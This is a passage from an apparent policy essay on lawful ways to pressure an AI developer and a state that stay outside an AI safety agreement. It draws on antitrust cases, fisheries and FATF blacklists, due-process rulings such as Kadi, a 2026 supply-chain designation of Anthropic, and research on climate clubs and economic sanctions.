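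Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition benefits the public. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, is more favourable to AI agreements. According to Clubic, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions that are a subordinate part of legitimate cooperation. His argument supports joint testing better than a boycott of F, because developers can test models together without punishing those who decline.

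### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics suspect that large developers want safety rules partly to keep out competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic.

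This can happen even if the companies act in good faith. A €5 million evaluation would cost F 0.25 percent of its yearly turnover, but it would cost a start-up with a yearly turnover of €10 million half of that turnover. Established developers may also base a standard on the tests they already run. The commentator aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when its competitors' models can meet it.

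Supporters of safety rules can answer that every safety requirement costs money, and that a dangerous model is no less dangerous because a small company made it. So far the critics argue mostly from companies' incentives and experience in other industries, not from cases in which an AI safety rule has driven out a competitor. Their concern is still a good reason to limit demanding tests to the most capable models, help small developers pay for them, and keep competitors from judging one another's results.

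Antitrust specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could address AI safety under existing law.

### Lawful ways to act together

Companies can write an open standard together. The safest kind has independent testers, an appeal process, and published, objective criteria that outsiders can meet without joining the group. Each company then decides for itself whether to deal with developers that fail the standard. The companies must also set the standard fairly. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield makers of steel electrical conduit from antitrust liability after they recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote against plastic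 conduit.

Companies can also ask the government to act against F. Since the *Noerr* case of 1961, in which railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, American antitrust law has protected joint petitioning even when the petitioners want to harm a competitor. The subscribers suing the four AI companies do not object to such petitioning, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But this protection does not cover boycotts. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees.

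An American state can authorise conduct that antitrust law would otherwise prohibit, but only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises the companies. The Indiana dentists claimed that state policy supported them, but the Court rejected this because nobody from the state was supervising their agreement. Congress could go further and require cloud providers to refuse unevaluated models. A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors, as Felstead argues about pauses. EU law similarly excuses companies when legislation leaves them no choice, but not when an official merely encourages them.

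Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter may persuade a court, but it does not stop customers, competitors or state governments from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also requires courts to judge some joint research under the rule of reason, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this and similar laws protect pacing agreements only in part.

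### Three cloud firms cut off Company F

Suppose three cloud firms together rent out 70 percent of the computing power available in the party states, and two of them sell models that compete with F's. All three agree in writing not to rent computers to F or offer its model until F signs their safety code.

In the United States, F could sue under Section 1 and would have a good argument that the boycott is illegal per se. The firms have market power, two of them compete with F, and they are denying it a service it needs to reach customers. They would reply that F has its own data centre and can use smaller cloud providers. If none of the three firms had an interest in a competing model, a court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason.

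The safety argument would not help the firms much under either approach. Each could protect its own systems and customers by refusing F alone, so they would struggle to explain why they needed an agreement. Requiring F to sign weakens their case further, because F could pass every test and still be cut off. If F proved that the boycott had cost it $20 million in profits from American customers, the court would triple the damages to $60 million and add F's legal costs. Losses outside the American market would be harder to recover in that court.

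F might have to bring the case itself rather than rely on the FTC. A 2025 FTC report listed the effect of cloud partnerships on access to computing power as an area to watch, but Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, dissented from that part, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*.

In the EU, the Commission would probably treat the agreement as a restriction by object, as it did the Skating Union's rules. The firms could not then rely on *Wouters*, and they would struggle to show under Article 101(3) that a joint boycott was indispensable.

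If the firms cancelled the agreement, they could still pursue much of its aim lawfully. Each could decide separately to accept only models that had passed a test by an independent laboratory, and apply that rule to its own models too. They could also jointly give regulators their evidence about F's model. If the Commission then restricted the model under the AI Act, each firm could stop offering it in the EU to comply with the law.

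F's downloadable weights would remain a problem, because a customer could rent an ordinary server from one of the three firms and run the model on it. A firm acting alone could forbid this in its terms of service. But if the three agreed to drop every customer who ran F's model, they would be treating those customers much as the Guild treated retailers on red cards.

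## Blacklists, and when an "unlawful" label justifies punishment

The dress Guild's red cards were a private blacklist, and antitrust law ended them. Governments and international bodies have far more freedom to keep blacklists, and some of the ships, countries and companies on their lists have broken no rule. A listing often has little direct effect, but it does harm when ports, banks and buyers respond by turning the listed actor away.

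### Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing

Regional organisations of states set catch limits for many fish stocks on the high seas, but the limits bind only member states. A shipowner can avoid them by registering a ship in a country that has not joined. An AI developer could avoid the AI agreement in much the same way by moving to State N.

Governments call the problem *illegal, unreported and unregulated* (IUU) fishing. The standard definitions are in a voluntary plan by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), FAO's *International Plan of Action to Prevent, Deter and Eliminate IUU Fishing* (2001):

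- Illegal fishing breaks a law or an international obligation that applies to the ship or its flag state, the country where it is registered.
- Unreported fishing is fishing that a crew fails to report, or misreports, contrary to national law or a regional organisation's procedures.
- Unregulated fishing includes fishing in a regional organisation's area by a ship from a non-member state, in a way that is inconsistent with the organisation's rules.

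The last definition covers outsiders. Under paragraph 3.4 of the plan, some unregulated fishing is "not in violation of applicable international law" and may not call for any measures. But the abbreviation IUU puts ships that fish this way in the same category as poachers. FAO elsewhere describes IUU fishing as breaking the rules or acting "at least with disregard for" them, but an outsider may lawfully disregard a rule that does not bind it.

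The plan recommends that regional organisations keep records of ships engaged in IUU fishing. It also suggests that if an organisation identifies a non-member's ship fishing in its area, ports may refuse the catch unless the ship can show that it fished consistently with the organisation's rules. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization had adopted a similar presumption against non-members' ships in 1997. Under the plan, states can also make it an offence for their own companies to do business with identified ships.

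These are strong measures for conduct that may be lawful, so the plan adds safeguards. Organisations should identify ships through agreed procedures that are fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. They should raise the problem with the flag state before taking measures against it. States should use trade measures only in exceptional cases, in line with WTO law, and after consulting the countries affected.

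The European Union turned these ideas into binding law in 2010. It bans imports of fish caught by ships on its IUU list, and it automatically adds ships that regional organisations have listed. It can also list a country and ban imports of fish caught by its ships. The European Commission first issues a warning, known as a yellow card, and gives the government a chance to respond. A red card and an import ban can follow. In March 2014, Belize, Cambodia and Guinea became the first countries on the list. Belize left it that December and Guinea in 2016, after reforms, but Cambodia stayed on it for more than a decade.

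The legal ground for a red card is that the country has failed to meet its duties under international law. Fisheries law gives outsiders such duties. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to cooperate in conserving fish on the high seas, and FAO concludes that a state outside a regional fisheries organisation must still cooperate with it, by applying its rules or adopting consistent ones. No treaty or settled custom gives N a comparable duty for AI models.

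The presumption would be easier to copy. A party state could tell its cloud providers to treat an unevaluated model from N as unsafe until Company F produced adequate test results. Those results would overcome the presumption whether or not N joined the agreement.

### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing through forty recommendations, which are not a treaty. *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021) reports that the FATF had 37 member jurisdictions and two regional organisations, but that more than 200 jurisdictions had committed themselves politically to the recommendations.

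In June 2000 FATF published its first list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories. It named 15, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas, none of which was then a member. Morris and colleagues note that FATF did this without comprehensively assessing each country. By 2006 it had listed 23 in total and had removed them all after they made reforms.

The present system relies on evaluations by experts from other governments. A country comes under review if, for example, it scores badly on 20 or more of the forty recommendations. It can also come under review for refusing to take part in a FATF regional body or to let its evaluation be published promptly. Refusal therefore leads to review, but whether the country is listed depends on what the reviewers find. A country under review for a poor evaluation has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan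 with it and may put it on the *grey list* of countries under increased monitoring. To leave the list, the country must complete nearly all of the plan and pass an inspection visit.

The *black list* is for countries that do not cooperate. Iran and North Korea have been on it for years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022. FATF asks all governments to make their banks apply extra checks to these countries and, in the worst cases, to take "counter-measures", such as limiting financial transactions. These differ from countermeasures in the law of state responsibility because FATF does not have to find that the country breached a duty.

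FATF has no power over banks, and grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction. Banks and investors may still do less business with listed countries because they treat the list as a measure of risk, according to *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019).

### What grey-listing costs a country

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, gives the best-known estimate of how grey-listing affects capital inflows. It covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and uses a machine-learning method called lasso to select control variables, such as growth and American interest rates. Inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. The GDP figures are quarterly, so a country that produces $25 billion a quarter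 would lose about $1.9 billion in inflows for that quarter.

Some of the change around a listing may be caused by the country's problems rather than by the listing. Kida and Paetzold found that money began to leave countries a few quarters before the announcement, which suggests that local investors already knew about those problems.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of publishing the decision from the effect of earlier adjustments. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. This is between a sixth and a third of the earlier estimate, though it measures a narrower effect. Inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

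Other researchers doubt that blacklisting has any general effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-ran models that had seemed to confirm one. In later work with fuller data, they found no significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio flows, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They point out that banks use many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they learn little from a list of countries. Governments may still reform because they believe listing will hurt them.

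Morris and colleagues found that, across 173 countries, listing was associated with worse results on several measures, especially from 2008 to 2015. After 2016 it was also associated with some better results, such as fewer bad loans. By then the grey list contained only countries that had committed to reform, and investors had come to expect them to leave it. The study does not establish what caused these correlations.

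Grey-listing probably reduces inflows in many countries, but by less than the figure of 7.6 percent. A similar list of countries with weak AI oversight would also have a fairness problem, because investors might avoid every technology company in N, including those that tested their models carefully. No international body yet evaluates how well governments supervise AI developers, so the first AI list would resemble FATF's list of 2000 more than its current one.

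### Unevaluated, unregistered, non-compliant, unlawful

"Unevaluated" and "unregistered" are factual descriptions of F's model. Anyone can check them by asking for the test report or searching the register, and they are true in both N and the party states. Neither label means that F has done anything wrong or that the model is dangerous.

"Non-compliant" implies that a rule applies to F. The description is correct under the EU's AI Act, which covers F's sales in the Union. Calling F non-compliant with the White House Accord would be misleading because F never signed it. "Unlawful" also implies that the rule is a law. F's release can therefore be unlawful in the EU but lawful in N. N's refusal to join the AI agreement is not unlawful anywhere.

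A party state that publishes a list should give it an accurate heading, such as "Models with no evaluation on file." The heading "Illegal and unevaluated models" would repeat the fault of the fisheries label, because readers could not tell whether a model was listed as illegal or only as unevaluated. An accurate factual label can justify a warning or a refusal to buy, but a government must show that F broke a law before punishing it.

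### When a measure counts as punishment

A government might try to escape the safeguards of criminal law by giving a punishment another name. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this in *Engel v. Netherlands* (1976), after Dutch soldiers challenged penalties that the army classed as disciplinary. Under the *Engel criteria*, the Court treats national law's classification of the offence as only a starting point, and also considers the kind of offence and the severity of the possible penalty. It found that two days of strict arrest were too short to count as a criminal penalty, but that several months in a disciplinary unit did count as one.

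A small fine can also be criminal in this sense. In 1984 the Court applied criminal safeguards to a German fine of 60 marks for careless driving, because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter. In 2011 it also treated a €6 million fine by Italy's competition authority as criminal, but accepted that a regulator could impose it as long as a court could fully review the decision.

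A €60 million fine on F would very probably count as criminal under this test. An order to stop selling the model until F has tested it probably would not, because the order addresses a possible danger and F can end the order by testing the model. If the order excluded F for five years, whatever its later tests showed, it would look like a punishment.

### Six conditions for punishing an outsider

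Punishment expresses blame, and it is fair to blame an actor only for breaking a rule that bound it at the time. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not a crime under national or international law when it took place. If a party state passes a registration law in June, it cannot fine F for releasing the model in March. If F is still selling the model in July, the state can require it to register, and fine it if it keeps selling without registering.

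The target must also have had clear notice of what the rule required. In 2012 the US Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity, because the Commission had announced its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. A law requiring "adequate" tests would raise the same problem if the regulator explained the word only after F's release.

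The authority must have jurisdiction over the target and the conduct. A party state's regulator has jurisdiction over F's sales in that state. The other parties to an AI agreement have none over N, and F's competitors have none over F.

An "unlawful" label justifies punishment only after a hearing and a finding based on evidence. The main European precedent concerns Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU copied the listing and froze his assets without giving him reasons or a hearing. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. It held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights when carrying out the Security Council's decision, though it did not review the decision itself. The Court accepted that officials may freeze assets without warning, since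 the owner could otherwise move them, but held that they must give reasons promptly afterwards.

The Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept him on the list. He won again in 2013, when the Court held that the authorities must prove at least one sufficiently specific reason with solid facts, and that judges must check those facts. The UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012, after eleven years. It had created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests from people on that list.

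The judgments matter for AI because party states might copy one another's lists, as the EU copied the UN's and still copies those of fisheries organisations. If State P lists F by mistake and ten other states adopt the entry, F should be able to challenge it in any of them. A presumption that F's model is unsafe may be enough to delay its sale, but a regulator must prove the breach before fining F.

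The law must fix a proportionate penalty in advance. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and carrying it abroad was legal. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be an excessive fine for a failure to report. Failing to register a harmless model is a similar offence and deserves a much smaller penalty than concealing a dangerous one.

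Finally, a listed actor needs a way off the list. A fine ends when the target pays it, but a listing can continue indefinitely. The authority should state what the actor must do, review the entry at regular intervals and allow an appeal. It should require only what the actor can do. If it required F to recall every downloaded copy of the weights, F could never leave the list.

### Why states cannot be criminals

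The International Law Commission once planned to call certain grave breaches by states "international crimes". Draft article 19 of its rules on state responsibility, which it provisionally adopted in 1976, listed examples including aggression, slavery, genocide and massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas. Supporters wanted to distinguish these acts from ordinary breaches, such as breaking a trade treaty.

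The International Law Commission had dropped the term "state crime" by 2001. Governments disagreed deeply about it, and the draft attached few consequences to such a crime that could be called penal. No court could try a state for a crime, and no procedure or scale of penalties existed. A fine on a state would also fall on its taxpayers, many of whom might have opposed the policy or been children at the time. A fine on a company hurts innocent shareholders and employees too, but a company is subject to a legislature and courts, and its shareholders can sell their shares.

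The final articles replace state crimes with a category of serious breaches of peremptory norms, the most basic rules of international law. Other states must cooperate to end such a breach by lawful means and must not recognise its results or help to maintain them. N's refusal to join an AI agreement falls well outside this category.

### Extreme risk and restraint before a breach

Some people will say these conditions are too slow for AI, because a government cannot wait for F to break a rule if a model could kill millions of people. They will add that a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to hold a trial.

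This is a strong argument for prevention. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in less than five months, before investigators had fully established the causes. Airlines that had broken no rule lost a lot of money, but few people thought the regulators should have waited for proof of a breach. By the same reasoning, a party state could suspend sales of F's model if it had credible evidence of a grave danger.

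The grounding was a preventive measure, not a punishment, because it depended on the danger and ended once regulators approved the repairs. A preventive measure against F should likewise go no further than the risk requires, apply equally to members' models that pose the same risk, and end when F shows that its model is safe enough. Calling a measure "preventive" should not protect it if it fails these tests. In 2010 a lower EU court questioned whether Kadi's asset freeze could still be called temporary and precautionary after almost ten years.

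States can also address the worry about acting too late by creating an offence. Legislatures punish drunk drivers who have not hurt anyone, because driving drunk is itself dangerous. A party state could similarly make it an offence to run a very large training project without a licence. It could then punish a developer before any harm occurs, but only after a breach.

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It shows how easily the two purposes can merge. Article I denies outsiders certain chips and activities "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth", a preventive reason. But the restriction depends on whether a state has joined, so it would also cover an outsider whose safeguards were as good as a member's. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption may be a reason to inspect a data centre, but it would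 not be enough to convict anyone of having that aim.

### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In 2026, two American courts considered whether the government had used a security label to punish the AI developer Anthropic for a refusal. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic wanted to keep safety restrictions and had not stayed outside a safety regime.

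On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that they also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

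That court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and called the government's record "slim". It found that the designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It also granted a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

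On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, under a different statute, by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute did not require malicious intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic could limit the model in ways that might make a defence system fail. MeriTalk reports that the majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, though Congress had been concerned with dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

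The majority also disagreed with Anthropic about fairness, finding that the Pentagon had promptly given it notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the court for excusing a lack of process because of urgency. According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November.

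The government's position is easiest to defend when it acts as a buyer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier's power to withhold technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. That is a sound reason for an army not to buy from the supplier. A ban on contractors' unrelated business with that supplier is harder to explain as prevention, because it covers dealings that do not affect military systems.

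If the appeals court's ruling stands, an American agency could probably exclude F's model from sensitive systems because F refused to have it tested. The agency would have to show a risk to those systems, but not that F had broken a law. Because the designation would not require a breach, another regulator could not use it as proof of one to fine F.

### Making superintelligence a crime against humanity

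One suggestion is to make building superintelligence a crime against humanity, which would punish the people who make the decisions. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it could prosecute F's directors but not F or N.

Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the Court, defines a crime against humanity as an act such as murder or extermination that forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The accused must know of the attack. Training a model is not an attack, even if it is reckless, and many developers sincerely believe that their work is safe. Article 22 forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy, so states would have to create a new crime to cover model training.

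The new crime would need a definition that developers could apply in advance. *If Anyone Builds It* defines superintelligence in its draft treaty as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition. The draft also limits computing power, which is a much clearer standard, but it lets the head of the treaty's agency change the limit immediately in an emergency. A lawful training run could therefore become prohibited within a day. A criminal law should give developers time to stop before they become liable.

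The proposed international crime of *ecocide* offers a partial model. In 2021 a panel of lawyers defined it as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. The damage would not have to occur. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute, but the parties have not adopted it. A similar offence for AI could cover people who knew of a substantial risk of mass death and went ahead anyway.

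Its reach would be limited, because the United States and China have not joined the Court, and amendments that add new crimes bind only the members that accept them. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a more practical approach by requiring each party to make the prohibited acts crimes under its own law, both for anyone on its territory and for its nationals anywhere. Under a similar AI agreement, a party state could prosecute one of its own citizens who directed a prohibited training run for F in N, but it normally could not prosecute N's citizens for work they did in N.

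Supporters of the stronger label can argue that no conduct deserves it more than risking everyone's life. But a conviction would require proof of what the accused knew, and experts disagree about how large the risk is. A national offence of knowingly exceeding a published limit without a licence would be easier to prove and would still allow prison sentences.

### The conditions applied to F and N

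The table assumes that F's model exceeds the AI Act's computing threshold and that the relevant duties already applied to it.

| Condition | Company F under the EU AI Act | State N under the AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule at the time | Yes: F had to notify the Commission and evaluate the model | No: N never consented |
| Clear notice | Yes: the EU published the threshold and the duties | N knows the text, but knowing a rule is not accepting it |
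| An authority with jurisdiction | The Commission, for the model's release in the EU | None |
| Evidence and a hearing | The Commission must prove the breach and hear F | No court can try N for a crime |
| A proportionate penalty fixed by law | At most €60 million | None exists |
| A way off the list | F notifies, evaluates and reduces the risks it finds | N shows adequate oversight, without having to join |

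The Commission can therefore punish F, but it should not start from the maximum. If F's late tests showed the model was harmless, F would have committed two serious procedural breaches without endangering anyone. A fine near €60 million would be easier to justify if F had suspected a danger and avoided testing so as not to confirm it.

If F had released the model only in N and nobody had supplied it elsewhere, the party states could still list it as unevaluated and refuse to buy it. But they could not fine F for breaking a registration law that did not apply to it.

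Nobody can punish N on any version of the facts, even if N ignored proof that F's model could help someone make a biological weapon. The party states may publish an accurate list, including N, of countries that do not require testing of advanced models. If N later adopted and enforced a testing law, they should remove N from the list even if it still refused to sign the agreement.

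## Whether penalties on outsiders bring them in

If State N stays out of the AI agreement, members can lawfully deny it chips, funding and some trade, although nobody can punish it for its choice. Whether it will join to avoid these losses depends on what it gains by staying out. Economists call any loss that members impose on an outsider a penalty, even if the outsider has broken no rule.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

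A *free rider* enjoys a benefit that others pay for. Suppose N and nine similar states can each adopt an AI safety law. The law costs a state that adopts it €100 million a year and makes all ten states, including those without such a law, €30 million a year better off. N's yearly result depends on its own choice and on what the others do:

| | N joins | N stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The nine others join | €200 million | €270 million |
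| Nobody else joins | −€70 million | €0 |

N is €70 million better off outside in both cases, because it saves €100 million and gives up only the €30 million that its own law would bring it. If every state reasons this way, none adopts the law, and each gains nothing instead of €200 million.

A penalty changes N's choice if it costs N more than €70 million a year. Nine members could reach that total by imposing about €8 million each, while two would have to impose €35 million each. Stricter rules require a larger penalty. Suppose a stricter law cost each adopting state €200 million, and each adoption brought every state €50 million. Full membership would then be worth €300 million to each state, but N would gain another €150 million by staying out.

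A threat is less convincing if carrying it out also hurts the members. Suppose that refusing to trade with N costs each member €10 million a year. The refusal pays if N gives in, because N's law is worth €30 million to each member. If N holds out, each member would do better to resume trade, and N may wait for them to do so.

### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club of countries that commit to a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product, because its main purpose is to make countries join.

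Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions. Each chooses whatever leaves it richest after climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions, and gains or losses from trade. Nordhaus combined carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent. For each combination, a computer started with a club of member regions, switched the membership of some randomly chosen regions, and kept the change if it benefited those regions. The club was stable once no group of regions could gain by switching.

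Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. A club of the countries with binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol also collapsed. With carbon at $12.50 or $25 a ton, tariffs of 2 or 3 percent were enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left some regions outside, because the cost of cutting emissions had risen steeply while the harm from the tariff had not. Six of the 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff produced no stable club.

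In one example, the other rich countries have joined the club and carbon costs $25 a ton. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion if it had a 4 percent tariff. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the club's tariffs and $36.7 billion from the tariffs the United States could charge the remaining outsiders. The club thus attracts members partly by letting them profit at outsiders' expense, and that profit disappears once everyone has joined.

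### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He would amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but outsiders would have little reason to accept the amendment. He also warns that his plan could damage the world trading system and is worth adopting only if the climate benefits justify that risk.

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, let outsiders retaliate with tariffs and found that the result depends on whether the club exceeds a threshold size. In a large club, the threat of tariffs still keeps members in. In a small one, retaliation does more harm than the club's tariffs can offset, so membership becomes less attractive than it would be without sanctions. They also cite Böhringer and Rutherford, who found that even a trade war would not be a credible threat against the United States because of its market power. In a summary of their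 later work, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider conclude that such a club needs both Europe and the United States.

A newer model is more optimistic. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also allow retaliation, but the club sets its trade penalties at the level that best serves its members. They looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join:

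| Founding members | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The best possible worldwide carbon price would cut emissions by 41 percent. The two models differ on whether Europe could start a club alone, perhaps partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's penalties are much heavier than Nordhaus's. In both, the founders' economic weight matters a great deal. Even very high tariffs may not bring every country into a more demanding club. The best club in a model by Bourany (2024) has a carbon price of $110 and a 50 percent tariff, and Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran still stay out.

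Governments have retaliated in practice. In 2012 the EU began to require foreign airlines to hold emission permits for flights to and from its airports. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress let the government forbid American airlines to comply. That November the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, before the first permits were due. The pressure still encouraged governments to agree on a global scheme for aviation emissions in 2016.

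### How the Montreal Protocol reached every state

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a treaty with trade bans can attract outsiders. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed it in September 1987, and about thirty parties had ratified it when it entered into force in January 1989. In September 2009 it became the first UN environmental treaty to include every UN member.

The economist Scott Barrett gives the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties much of the credit for bringing countries in, and Hagen and Schneider cite him for the view that it worked as a threat. South Korea, for example, made ozone-depleting chemicals and exported goods that used them, so it stood to lose customers, and it joined in 1992. The economist Ulrich Wagner estimated from ratification dates that, overall, countries joined sooner because others had joined. A trade ban would have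 this effect, since an outsider loses more trade as the membership grows, but other links between countries could also explain it.

But the ban alone did not bring in China and India, which stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. The parties planned to spend $160 million over three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to phase out the chemicals.

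Cheap substitutes made the ozone treaty easier to accept. The chemical company DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making the main ozone-depleting gases, and it expected to sell replacements. American officials had estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, so the country had no reason to free-ride.

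Nobody can measure exactly how much the ban contributed, because the fund and the substitutes appeared within a few years of it and nearly every state eventually joined. The ban probably mattered most to trading countries such as South Korea, while money mattered most to China and India. A threat to exclude N from trade would be weaker if complying with the AI agreement were expensive and nobody offered to share the cost.

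### How often economic sanctions succeed

The general record of sanctions is less encouraging. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known list in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They define sanctions as a government withdrawing, or threatening to withdraw, customary trade or financial relations. Their 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914, of which they count 40, about a third, as successes.

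They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case with two scores of 3 therefore qualified, even if the target conceded only part of what the sender wanted and other pressures also played a role.

In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 percent of all cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or used, and if there was no more credible explanation for the concession. Of the other 35, he judged that force had decided 18, the target had not conceded in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear.

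The two figures differ largely because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force in serious disputes, while Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions help, including alongside other measures. Pape's figure is the better guide for a government that plans to rely on sanctions alone.

The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covers 204 episodes and again finds success in about a third. Sanctions succeeded in roughly half of the episodes with modest aims, but less often when the sender wanted a major change. The Global Sanctions Data Base, first released in 2020 with 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, bases its success ratings mainly on governments' own statements. In its data, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell.

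### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

These figures may understate how effective threats are, because the governments that most fear sanctions may give in before the sender imposes any. The sender then imposes sanctions mainly on governments that have already decided to endure them.

South Korea signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until April 1975, when Canada and the United States were making nuclear supplies depend on ratification. Early the next year it dropped a plan to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium, after the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence as well as for nuclear technology, whereas India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite an American law that made sanctions automatic.

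In a 2003 study of American threats over trade, labour rights and the environment, Daniel Drezner found that disputes that ended at the threat stage brought larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions. A later dataset by Clifton Morgan and colleagues includes 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005. It will miss some threats made in private, and it cannot include governments that changed course before anyone threatened them.

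Most of these cases concern demands to change a policy, not to join a treaty. They still suggest that the party states should make a clear and limited demand before N has invested heavily in resisting it. Asking N to require safety tests for advanced models is fairly modest, while asking it to stop developing such models is much closer to the major policy changes that sanctions seldom achieve.

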